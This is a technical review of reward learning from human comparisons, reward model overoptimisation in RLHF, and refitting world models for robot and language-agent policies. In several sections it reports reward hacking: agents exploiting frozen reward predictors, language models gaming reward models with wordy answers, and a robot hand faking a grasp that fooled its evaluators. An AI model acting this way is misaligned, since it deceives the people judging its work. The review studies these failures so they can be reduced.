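A Decision Transformer needs a reward for every recorded step. For many tasks nobody has written a reward function, though people can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a reward predictor on human judgements and a policy to maximise its output. They taught the simulated hopper to do backflips with 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of human work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the predictor's output as a prediction of how much a human evaluator would approve of the agent's current behaviour.

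The policy acts in the real game or simulator, so the states it visits are real, not predicted, and errors can't build up from one state to the next as they do in a world model. The policy can still exploit the predictor by finding behaviour whose predicted reward is too high.

### From comparisons to a reward

A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair. The probability of each choice comes from the formula *RENEW* uses for judgements of realism, with each clip's total predicted reward in place of its log-probability. If the predicted totals are 3 and 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Fitting adjusts the predictor to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers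 at random, so that a few careless answers wouldn't distort the fit.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" averaged the outputs of three networks trained to predict human preferences and used the result as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy kept acting while people compared clips of its behavior and the networks were refitted to those comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward.

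### Asking only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the comparisons matters by collecting all of them at the start, when the policy was still untrained. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so human error played no part. The resulting policies performed poorly on both the robot tasks and the Atari games.

In Pong, training with a frozen predictor of human approval sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues say the predictor captured only part of the true reward because the states the policy visits change during training. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so the early clips presumably contained many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for.

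Their usual procedure for Atari took 500 comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest from later play. It trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight, whereas the helicopter method kept all its data.

### A finished reward model and a new player

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games, some of them hard to explore, and started each policy from expert demonstrations. Its procedure was a form of alternating refinement with 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, an annotator (usually a program that knew the game score) compared new clips, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. A full run used 6,800 comparisons.

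They then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This should be easier, because the new agent has a fully trained reward model from its first step. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained in the usual way in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell sharply.

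A reward model that had just been used in one agent's successful run therefore failed with a different agent. The comparisons had corrected the errors that the first agent ran into, but the new agent presumably found others. The passive Atari and DreamerV3 learners had a similar problem with recorded data that had worked well for another agent.

Some of these errors concern timing. The learned reward matched the true one better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues think that agents can exploit reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the predicted reward comes just before the agent takes a prize, the agent could keep approaching the prize without taking it. Comparisons also contain little information about the size of rewards, because a 10-point clip is ranked below an 11-point clip and a 100-point clip in the same way.

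When the reward model keeps learning, an annotator can mark down an exploit once it makes up a noticeable part of the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued feedback, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

How quickly the annotator can respond to an exploit depends on the number of labels. Under the published schedule, a full run collects roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at first and about 5 near the end. An exploit that fills a tenth of the agent's play at that point would appear in about one of those 5 comparisons. The schedule saves labeling effort, but it collects the fewest labels when the policy is most skilled.

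### How far a language model can follow a fixed reward model

Developers of language models use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is the policy. The same covariate shift occurs, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it can lead to repetitive or wordy answers that get high predicted scores but people dislike.

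*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

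The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the peak is 0.74, at a divergence of about 55. By a divergence of about 400 the whole gain has gone.

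Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so the gold score fell off later. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap in their work.

A penalty for moving away from the initial policy, like the one in Dreamer 4, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. A test score therefore has some use in comparing reward models trained on the same kind of data, even if it doesn't show when to stop optimising.

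Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what refitting should achieve. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

Refitting therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. In the made-up example, four rounds would raise the score at a divergence of 55 from 0.74 to 1.76.

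The $\alpha$ term doesn't change. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to responses outside the training data and interpret part of $\alpha$ as the effect of selecting for noise, which is the optimizer's curse from the Doom case. On this reading, refitting reduces the harm from covariate shift but leaves the disappointment from picking whatever scores highest. They didn't test the prediction, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

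### Four rounds of refitting

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested updating the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold model standing in for human judges compared the answers, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Most variants ran with eight random seeds.

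In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, training the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original weights gave much better results and kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. The gap between predicted and gold scores narrowed with every round, but most variants gained little after the third. That agrees with the shrinking gains in Gao and colleagues' formula, although it isn't a direct test, because each round restarted from the original policy.

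Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design. In each round, the reward model's scores again diverged from the gold model's once the policy moved far enough from the answers the reward model was trained on.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the old data. Pooling all four sets of comparisons worked better than training on the latest set alone or on a sample of the same size from all four. Part of the pool's advantage is its size. But even with only 1,000 comparisons, fourth-round reward models held up much better than first-round ones, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling, although combinations of larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, came close by the fourth round.

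The results depended heavily on where the policy restarted. A policy that continued from its previous weights over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had less variety to learn from. Starting partway between the old starting point and the newly trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

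A better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Restarting from the original weights avoids the problem, but it discards each round's progress and limits how far the policy can go. Ibarz and colleagues' agents did recover from temporary exploits without a restart, perhaps because new comparisons arrived every 100,000 steps, before the policy had moved far.

### Updating both in one step

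Shortening the rounds to a single training step gives a joint update, in which predictor and policy both change in the same step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on mathematics problems with known answers. In each step the policy writes several solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them against the known answer, and the policy shifts towards the higher-scoring ones. The reward model then trains on one correct and one incorrect solution.

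The labels come from a rule-based checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct ones, often because of unusual formatting. Its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. Hong and colleagues take the correct solution from those the checker accepts and have another language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer.

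Hong and colleagues warn that a policy can find output patterns that a fixed reward model wrongly scores highly, and that this can ruin the later stages of training. They report that training the policy and reward model together reduced such exploitation, but raised average accuracy by only 0.54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A weakness of the design is its use of artificial wrong solutions as negative examples. A wrong answer that the policy finds and the reward model overrates doesn't become a negative example. In Ibarz and colleagues' work, an annotator could mark down the exploit itself.

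*CoRe* (2026) trains a video generator with a reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video. The generator learns to exploit a fixed reward model, so *CoRe* continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

Joint updates carry a risk of their own. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, an evaluator and a policy that adapt too closely to each other can collapse into shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them. In Hong and colleagues' method the known answers provide that correction, but most writing tasks have no answer key. Ibarz and colleagues met another kind of trouble when they let the policy and the reward model share some of their weights, which destabilised training. (A later section covers the conditions under which two moving learners stay stable.)

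### Labels cost money and can be wrong

A model that predicts states gets the correct answer from the real environment at every step, while a reward model needs a person to judge the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. At Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a full run requires about nine hours of judging, and the compared clips still cover less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps. Longer or more technical material must take more time to judge.

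This expense is one reason so many of these experiments use a program or a larger model as the labeller. The substitution makes the effect of covariate shift easier to measure, but it removes any difference between what the labeller prefers and what the engineer wants. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, 5–10% of the labels were wrong. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes at least tend to average out as labels accumulate.

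Updating the predictor doesn't correct annotators' consistent misjudgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped some agents in repetitive behaviour. These problems arose even though the annotators were judging the agents' recent play throughout.

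Human preferences can also improve on the official reward. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated ant stood upright, the ant learned faster from their labels than from the same number of labels generated from the official reward.

Human errors of judgement are hardest to catch when the behaviour looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The people who watched the clips approved, so a reward model could predict their approval perfectly and still reward the fake grasp. Further comparisons by the same people, from the same view, would only reinforce the error.

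## Robot policies trained inside video predictors: refining in turns

The people who approved of the robotic hand's fake grasp were watching real video. When a robot policy practises inside a video predictor, the video is a prediction, so a grasp that would fail in reality can succeed on screen.

Several research groups trained robots this way in 2025 and 2026. They started with a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The policy had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could improve it further, but on a physical robot every attempt takes time, and someone has to put the objects back.

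The researchers therefore train a world model to generate the next video frames from recent frames and an action chunk. The policy uses the generated frames to choose its next chunk, the world model continues the video, and a separate network judges the result. To keep the world model accurate as the policy improves, most of these projects use some form of alternating refinement, in which the robot records new attempts and the researchers refit the world model before the policy practises again.

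### Demonstrations contain few failures

A world model trained on demonstrations can be too optimistic even before the policy changes. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this with a robot arm on tasks such as scooping peanuts, opening a book and wiping a whiteboard. They fed the recorded movements from 50 short clips of the robot handling an object into the world model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

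The real attempt had failed in 20 of the clips, and a world model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of them. When the training data also included the policy's own attempts, that number fell to 1. The new model missed slightly more of the real successes, 4 of 30 instead of 2.

Suppose a policy makes 100 imagined attempts in each world model, and 40 of each 100 would succeed in reality. At these error rates, the first model shows about 37 real successes and 33 false ones, so nearly half of the apparent successes would reinforce actions that fail in reality. The second model shows about 35 real successes and 3 false ones.

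XPENG's robotics team, which describes a world model for a humanoid robot in *XPACE* (2026), collected failed attempts for the same reason. A world model trained only on successes tends to predict success even when the movements are wrong. Both groups train the world model on failures but leave them out when the policy learns by imitation, because the policy would learn to repeat the failures.

Guo and colleagues ran two rounds of refinement. In each round, the robot made 50 real attempts in each of five task categories. The world model then trained for 50,000 steps on all the attempts so far, mixed with the large robot dataset it first learned from. Finally, the policy made 500 imagined attempts per task and learned to imitate the successful attempts, both imagined and real.

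Average success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Imagined data accounted for 11.6 of these points, judging by comparison with a policy that imitated only real successes. Most of the gain therefore came from the robot's own attempts and needed no world model.

### Starting near the decisive moment

Errors build up in longer imagined videos, as in any long rollout. The world model learns from real frames but has to continue from frames it generated itself, which creates a separate covariate shift.

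Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, changed the world model in two ways to limit this build-up. They always gave it the episode's first real frame along with the most recent ones, and during training they added a little noise to the recent frames so that it learned to handle imperfect input. On 512-frame videos, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images was 37 with both changes, 74 without the first frame, and 45 without the noise.

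They also shortened the predictions. An ordinary imagined attempt starts at the beginning of an episode. Because the model expects five frames of context, it receives the first frame five times:

$$[o_0,\;o_0,\;o_0,\;o_0,\;o_0].$$

In a key-frame rollout, the imagined attempt starts at a frame $T$ shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail:

$$[o_0,\;o_{T-3},\;o_{T-2},\;o_{T-1},\;o_T].$$

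The model then has real images of the gripper next to the object, and only has to predict what happens from there.

Suppose each generated stretch of video has a 2% chance of containing a serious physical error. A rollout of 30 stretches then has a $0.98^{30}$, or 55%, chance of containing no such errors. If the rollout starts 5 stretches before the end, the chance is 90%.

Janner and colleagues' branched rollouts use the same idea but start from randomly chosen recorded states. Jiang and colleagues instead choose $T$ once for each task, based on when the starting policy usually begins to fail. This takes little compute, but an improved policy may fail at other moments.

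Each policy update compares a group of imagined rollouts and makes the actions in the better ones more probable. The formula averages over the steps of each rollout, up to the first success, so each step of a short key-frame rollout has more influence than a step of a long rollout, where the video is more likely to have drifted.

### One refit in simulation

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. The simulator took the place of the real world, and the video model had to predict what the simulator would show. For each suite of ten tasks, they proceeded as follows:

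1. Record 1,500 attempts by the starting policy and train the world model on them.
2. Train the policy inside the world model.
3. Record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and refit the world model.
4. Continue training the policy inside the refitted model.

The table shows percentage success rates for starting policies that had seen one demonstration per task. "Online learning" applies the same kind of reinforcement learning directly in the simulator. WMPO is an earlier method that trains the policy in a video model without refitting that model. Every method used 2,500 attempts per suite.

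| Suite | Starting policy | Online learning | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| Object | 36.4 | 45.2 | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 77.4 |
| Long | 13.8 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| Average | 40.5 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 69.5 |

Online learning scored low mainly because it usually needs far more attempts than the small budget allowed. When the starting policy had learned from the full set of demonstrations, it already averaged 88.1%, which left less room for improvement. The other three methods reached 89.7%, 92.4% and 96.0%.

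Refitting alone does not explain the difference of almost 19 points between WMPO and WoVR, because WoVR also uses a different video model and key-frame rollouts. Jiang and colleagues separated these effects for the Spatial and Object suites in an ablation, changing or removing one part at a time. The WMPO figure below is the average of its two scores in the table above.

| Method | Attempts used to train the world model | Average success (%) |
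|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 2,500 by the starting policy | 66.6 |
| WoVR, no refit | 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| WoVR, no refit | 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| WoVR, no key frames | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 79.7 |
| WoVR, complete | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5 |

With the same amount of data, refitting on the improved policy's attempts raised success from 77.5% to 82.5%. This gain accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points by which the complete method outperforms WMPO. The other 11 were present before any refitting, so they must come from the better video model, the key frames and other differences.

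The source of the extra data mattered more than the amount. Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7. One would expect this from Ross and Bagnell's theory.

The training curves also support this. Before the refit, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, which suggests the policy was exploiting the model's errors. The two curves were closer after the refit.

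Jiang and colleagues report only one figure per variant, so another training run might change the five-point gain somewhat. They also didn't run the ablation on the Long suite, where WMPO gained nothing and WoVR gained 22 points. Predictions have to stay accurate for longest there, so the refit may have mattered more, or the improved video model may explain most of the gain.

### Real robots, without a refit

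Jiang and colleagues also tested two physical robots, a Franka Panda arm and a less precise AgileX Piper arm. The table shows successes out of 30 trials for each task.

| Robot and task | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka: put a banana on a plate | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Franka: put bread in a toaster | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Franka: open a drawer | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Piper: fold a towel | 3 | 3 | 6 |
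| Piper: put a cube in a box | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Piper: put a tomato in a box and close it | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Average success rose from 51% to 80% on the Franka and from 16% to 29% on the Piper. Each task had only 30 trials, so many of the individual differences are uncertain. In the drawer task, for example, WoVR succeeded in just one more trial than WMPO.

These results aren't evidence for refitting, because Jiang and colleagues skipped that step on the real robots to save effort. They recorded attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different stages of its imitation training, and trained the world model once on all of them. For each Franka task, they used 120 attempts in total. The different versions made different mistakes, so the data were more varied than one policy's attempts would have been. (Chen and colleagues' DreamerV3 experiments also favoured varied data.)

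So a policy can improve a lot inside a fixed world model. But the real-robot runs don't show how much more it would have improved if the model had been refitted, because they included no refitted model for comparison.

### Searching from saved moments

Unlike a physical robot, a world model can return to the exact moment before a ball was released, if the software has saved the frames and other information the model was predicting from. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to compare many actions from the same situation.

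Each search starts from a recorded attempt, divided into action chunks. The software returns to a point between two chunks, has the policy choose a different action, and simulates the result in the world model. A reward model then estimates whether the simulated attempt succeeded. The software also saves points within the simulated attempts, so the search can branch from them without regenerating what came before.

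There are far too many branches to try them all, so the search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It mostly follows branches that have succeeded often so far, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. One search generates about 256 action chunks.

The estimated value of an action $a_i$ is the share of imagined continuations after it that succeeded, $\hat q_i$. The software divides this by the value of the best alternative from the same point, $\hat q_{\max}$, and turns the result into a grade from 1 to 5:

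$$b_i=\min\left(5,\;1+\left\lfloor 5\,\frac{\hat q_i}{\hat q_{\max}}\right\rfloor\right).$$

In one of the curling searches, two of three continuations succeeded after one action, and one of three succeeded after a different action. The first action gets a grade of 5, and the second, with half the value, gets $1+\lfloor2.5\rfloor=3$. The policy learns to produce actions of a requested grade, and on the robot the software always requests 5. The requested grade resembles the target return of a Decision Transformer, but it is relative to other actions taken from the same point.

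Two or three continuations can easily mislead by chance. When the grades differ, the search therefore repeats each action until it has been tried at least five or nine times, depending on the task, if the budget allows. Like the retests in Ha and Schmidhuber's imagined Doom, these extra tries reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the world model's errors, such as a wooden block that stays upright when it should topple.

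Luo and colleagues therefore keep updating the world model while the policy learns. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Each update consists of 400 training steps on the real attempts collected so far, both successes and failures, followed by 100 steps that keep video generation fast.

The robot, the searches and the two training processes all run at the same time, so this is close to a joint update. But each search keeps the versions of the policy and world model that it started with, which means that a sudden update can't distort its comparison between actions. (WAM-RL, a robot method in the later section on joint updates, is relevant to the risks of changing both together.)

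### What the updates contribute

The three test tasks were pulling wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it, throwing a ball into a bucket, and playing tabletop curling against a person. The starting policy had already used a method called RECAP to learn from demonstrations and real attempts.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with their own reproduction of *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which also trains in a world model but doesn't return to earlier points to compare actions. Success rates are in per cent.

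| | Block extraction | Ball tossing | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 150 | 90 | 135 |
| Starting policy | 56.0 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| RISE, reproduced | 58.7 | 28.9 | 52.6 |
| Rollback, frozen world model | 64.7 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| Rollback, complete | 69.3 | 40.0 | 64.4 |

The complete method gained 13 to 15 points on each task in about eight hours with one robot. It also beat the average success rates of three people doing the tasks by hand, which were 31.5% for throws and 58.4% for curling games.

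Freezing the world model removed almost all of the gain on two tasks. In ball tossing, the policy trained with the frozen model made 24 successful throws out of 90, one more than at the start, while the complete method, which kept training the world model, made 36. In curling, the frozen version won 71 of 135 games, the starting policy 69 and the complete method 87.

In block extraction, by contrast, the frozen version achieved about two-thirds of the complete method's gain. The remaining difference was only 7 successes in 150 trials, which could easily be chance. The updates had a clearer effect on precision, raising the share of trials in which the robot hit the intended block from 79% to 89%. They also raised the average number of blocks extracted in a row from 1.9 to 2.6.

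The differences in ball tossing and curling are each about twice their standard error. Across the three tasks together, luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But results varied a lot between starting positions. From one position in the block task, the frozen version succeeded in 76% of trials and the complete version in 56%.

Luo and colleagues replayed the movements from 64 real curling episodes in both the frozen and the updated world model. In the last quarter of each episode, the average error per pixel was 23.7 in the frozen model and 14.5 in the updated one. In one episode, the frozen model moved a second stone into the target area while the real stone was still sliding towards it. An error like that changes the score, and therefore the grade of the action.

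This comparison favours the updated model because its training data included those 64 episodes. The comparison shows that the model learned from the robot's experience, but not how well it predicts new attempts. The policy's success in real trials is better evidence that the updates helped.

### How often to refit

VLAW's two rounds follow nearly the same schedule as WoVR's single refit. In both, the world model first learns from attempts by the starting policy and later from attempts by the improved one. The methods differ more in how much real data they need and how they handle failures.

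| Method | Refits on an improved policy's attempts | Real attempts | Use of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | None | A fixed set of recordings | Train the world model and the policy |
| WoVR, simulated tasks | One | 150 per task, then 100 | Train the world model |
| VLAW | One | 50 per task category in each round | Train the world model |
| Rollback | Repeated small updates | What one robot records in about eight hours | Train the world model, and the policy with a grade of 1 |

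VLAW may need fewer attempts because its world model was already trained on a large robot dataset, whereas WoVR started with a general video generator. The policy can also learn from failures if its training method marks them as failures. Rollback marks them with grades, and WoVR compares imagined failures with better attempts.

Yang and colleagues avoid refitting the world model by staying close to recorded situations. Starting from each one, the policy runs for at most two consecutive action chunks inside the world model. A second network estimates how much progress those chunks made, so the world model never has to predict the end of the task. The policy also continues to train on recorded data. In their tests on sorting bricks from a conveyor belt, the success rate was 50% when recorded data made up 60% of the training mix, 5% when it made up 10%, and 30% when it made up 90%.

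It is still unclear whether many small updates work better than one large refit. The ablations compare one refit with none, or continual updates with none, and they use different robots and tasks. A fair test would give both schedules the same number of real-world attempts.

The tasks were also short, and all took place at a table or similar workstation. A ball-tossing attempt lasts at most 4 seconds and a block extraction about 23. Jiang and colleagues expect prediction errors to build up more in longer tasks and on robots that move around. The computing power required could also become an obstacle, since Luo and colleagues used 48 high-end graphics processors to improve a policy for one robot and one task.

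All the results come from groups testing their own methods, and the two sets of results for RISE differ widely. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RISE beat RECAP by 35 to 45 percentage points on three tasks. In Luo and colleagues' reproduction, the advantage was only 1.5 to 3.3 points. The two groups used different robots, tasks and world models, so both results may be correct, but neither reliably predicts how much RISE would gain on a new task.

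## Language agents that predict what their environment will return

The robots' world models had to generate video, but a language agent, meaning a language model that acts by writing commands, needs a world model that predicts text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these text world models, which use the current state and a proposed action to predict the resulting web page, terminal output, tool response or user reply.

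Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in small text games about household tasks and science experiments. Web pages are harder to predict because they are long and a click usually changes only a small part. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes a model that predicts only the changes and applies them to the current page. The model learned from recorded web sessions, and an agent then practises on the pages the model generates.

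Accurately predicted text can still be useless to the agent. A predicted shop page may match the real one almost word for word but leave out the product the agent is looking for. This is the same objective mismatch as in the cartpole experiments.

### Learning to predict before learning to win

SPA, the method in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, uses one network as both predictor and policy. The researchers developed it after finding a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. That training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. This suggests that the policy had settled on a narrow set of solutions.

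They attribute the problem to unfamiliar states. The model receives each 6 × 6 puzzle as rows of symbols, with seven possible symbols per cell. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 164, whereas guessing among the seven symbols at random would give 7. Adding a sentence with the coordinates of the player, box and target lowered the model's perplexity to about 20.

SPA adds these coordinates and then trains the model as follows:

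1. The untrained model plays. Each time, it writes down the current state, a plan, the state it expects and its next few moves.
2. Software replaces the states the model wrote with the true ones from the simulator. The plans and moves stay as they were.
3. The model trains on the corrected text for five epochs, or passes through the data.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving puzzles, with no extra reward for accurate predictions.

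The table shows success rates in per cent after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. All rows except the first include the coordinates.

| Training before reinforcement learning | One attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None, symbols only | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| None | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Own play, 1 epoch | 29.2 | 52.7 |
| Own play, 5 epochs (SPA) | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| Own play, states left uncorrected | 39.2 | 44.2 |
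| Random moves, 1 epoch | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Random moves, 5 epochs | 20.2 | 50.0 |

The coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA gains on single attempts, and learning to predict accounts for the other 7. Over eight attempts, learning to predict adds about 16 points. Without the coordinates, it raised single-attempt success from 25.6% to 36.3%.

The benefit appears only during reinforcement learning. Immediately after the prediction training, the model solved 8.3% of puzzles in one attempt, about half as many as before.

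The share of correct predictions in the policy's own play rose from 31.9% at the start of reinforcement learning to an average of 46.6% over steps 301 to 500, even though the policy was changing and the model had learned to predict from its untrained play. More than half of the predictions were still wrong, so the researchers treat the predictor as a good starting point for reinforcement learning and don't use it as a simulator.

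### What the random moves changed

When uniformly random moves replaced the model's own, the final success rate after five epochs was 20.2%, about a third of SPA's and far below the 52.7% that the model reached with no prediction training.

This is weaker evidence against random data than it looks, because the random version also replaced every plan with the same sentence, "I will push the box to the target." The training loss covered the plans and moves as well as the states, so the model learned to produce random moves alongside a sensible goal.

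The result after one epoch suggests that this imitation caused much of the drop in performance. With the coordinates but no training, the model solved 15.7% of puzzles. After one epoch of training on random data and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 0.1%. Missing knowledge about some states can't easily explain a fall below the starting point. More likely, the model had become so bad at playing that it had almost no successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

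A cleaner test would compute the training loss only on the states, for both kinds of data, so that neither model imitated any moves. Chen and colleagues' DreamerV3 agents didn't have this problem when they learned from exploration data, because their policies trained in the world model instead of copying the recorded actions. The SPA results also come from single training runs, so the ablation can't show how much of the drop in performance is due to poor coverage.

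### A control with mismatched results

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a better control with a related method in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Their model learns from reward and learns to predict the next observation simultaneously, using the same rollouts for both. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

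| Training | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward and prediction | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| Same, with results shuffled between actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Same, with random words as results | 69.8 | 60.8 |
| Reward and prediction, standard loss | 68.5 | 57.2 |

Shuffling removed most of the gain, although the model still trained on the same text. The benefit therefore comes mainly from learning which action leads to which result.

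The last row shows that prediction can also harm the policy. The standard loss for a word to which the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Lu and colleagues used $1-p$ instead and skipped words that the model already predicted well enough. The two losses push the model's score for the correct word upwards with strengths

$$1-p \quad\text{and}\quad p(1-p).$$

For a random product code with $p=0.01$, these are 0.99 and about 0.01. With the standard loss, much of the model's training goes toward text that nobody could predict. This makes the policy perform worse because it shares the same weights.

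### Guessing tool outputs to save time

In *ObsSpec* (2026), Montgomery, Zhang and Wang use a separate predictor for a different purpose, to shorten the wait for tools. Their agents solve tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The agents spend nearly half their time waiting for commands to finish, and reinforcement learning needs a great many episodes.

While a command runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts the command's output. The policy, which has 8 or 32 billion parameters, starts writing its next command as if the prediction were correct. If the real output matches the prediction exactly, the policy keeps what it has written. Otherwise, the software discards that text and the policy starts again from the real output.

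Suppose a command takes 1.7 seconds to run, predicting its output takes 0.1 seconds, and writing the next command takes 1.2 seconds. Without a prediction, the agent writes the next command after the first finishes, so it can run that command at $1.7+1.2=2.9$ seconds. With a correct prediction, the agent has the next command ready at $0.1+1.2=1.3$ seconds and can run it when the first finishes, at 1.7 seconds.

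The predictor trains on the same rollouts as the policy. If $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a rollout and $O$ is the set of positions that belong to tool outputs, its loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}\log q(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}),$$

where $q$ is the predictor's probability for a token given everything before it. In other words, a mask removes every token outside the tool outputs from the loss. The predictor therefore reads the policy's commands but doesn't learn to write them, unlike the SPA model with its random moves. The set $O$ includes the marker that ends each output, so that the predictor learns when to stop.

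With the 8-billion-parameter policy, 66.4% of predictions matched exactly, 30.5% were wrong, and in the remaining cases the command finished before the prediction did. Commands that create a folder normally print nothing, and the predictor got their output right 97% of the time. It almost never correctly predicted the output of the command that prints the date and time. The method reduced the time per episode by 9.3% for the smaller policy and 14.2% for the larger one.

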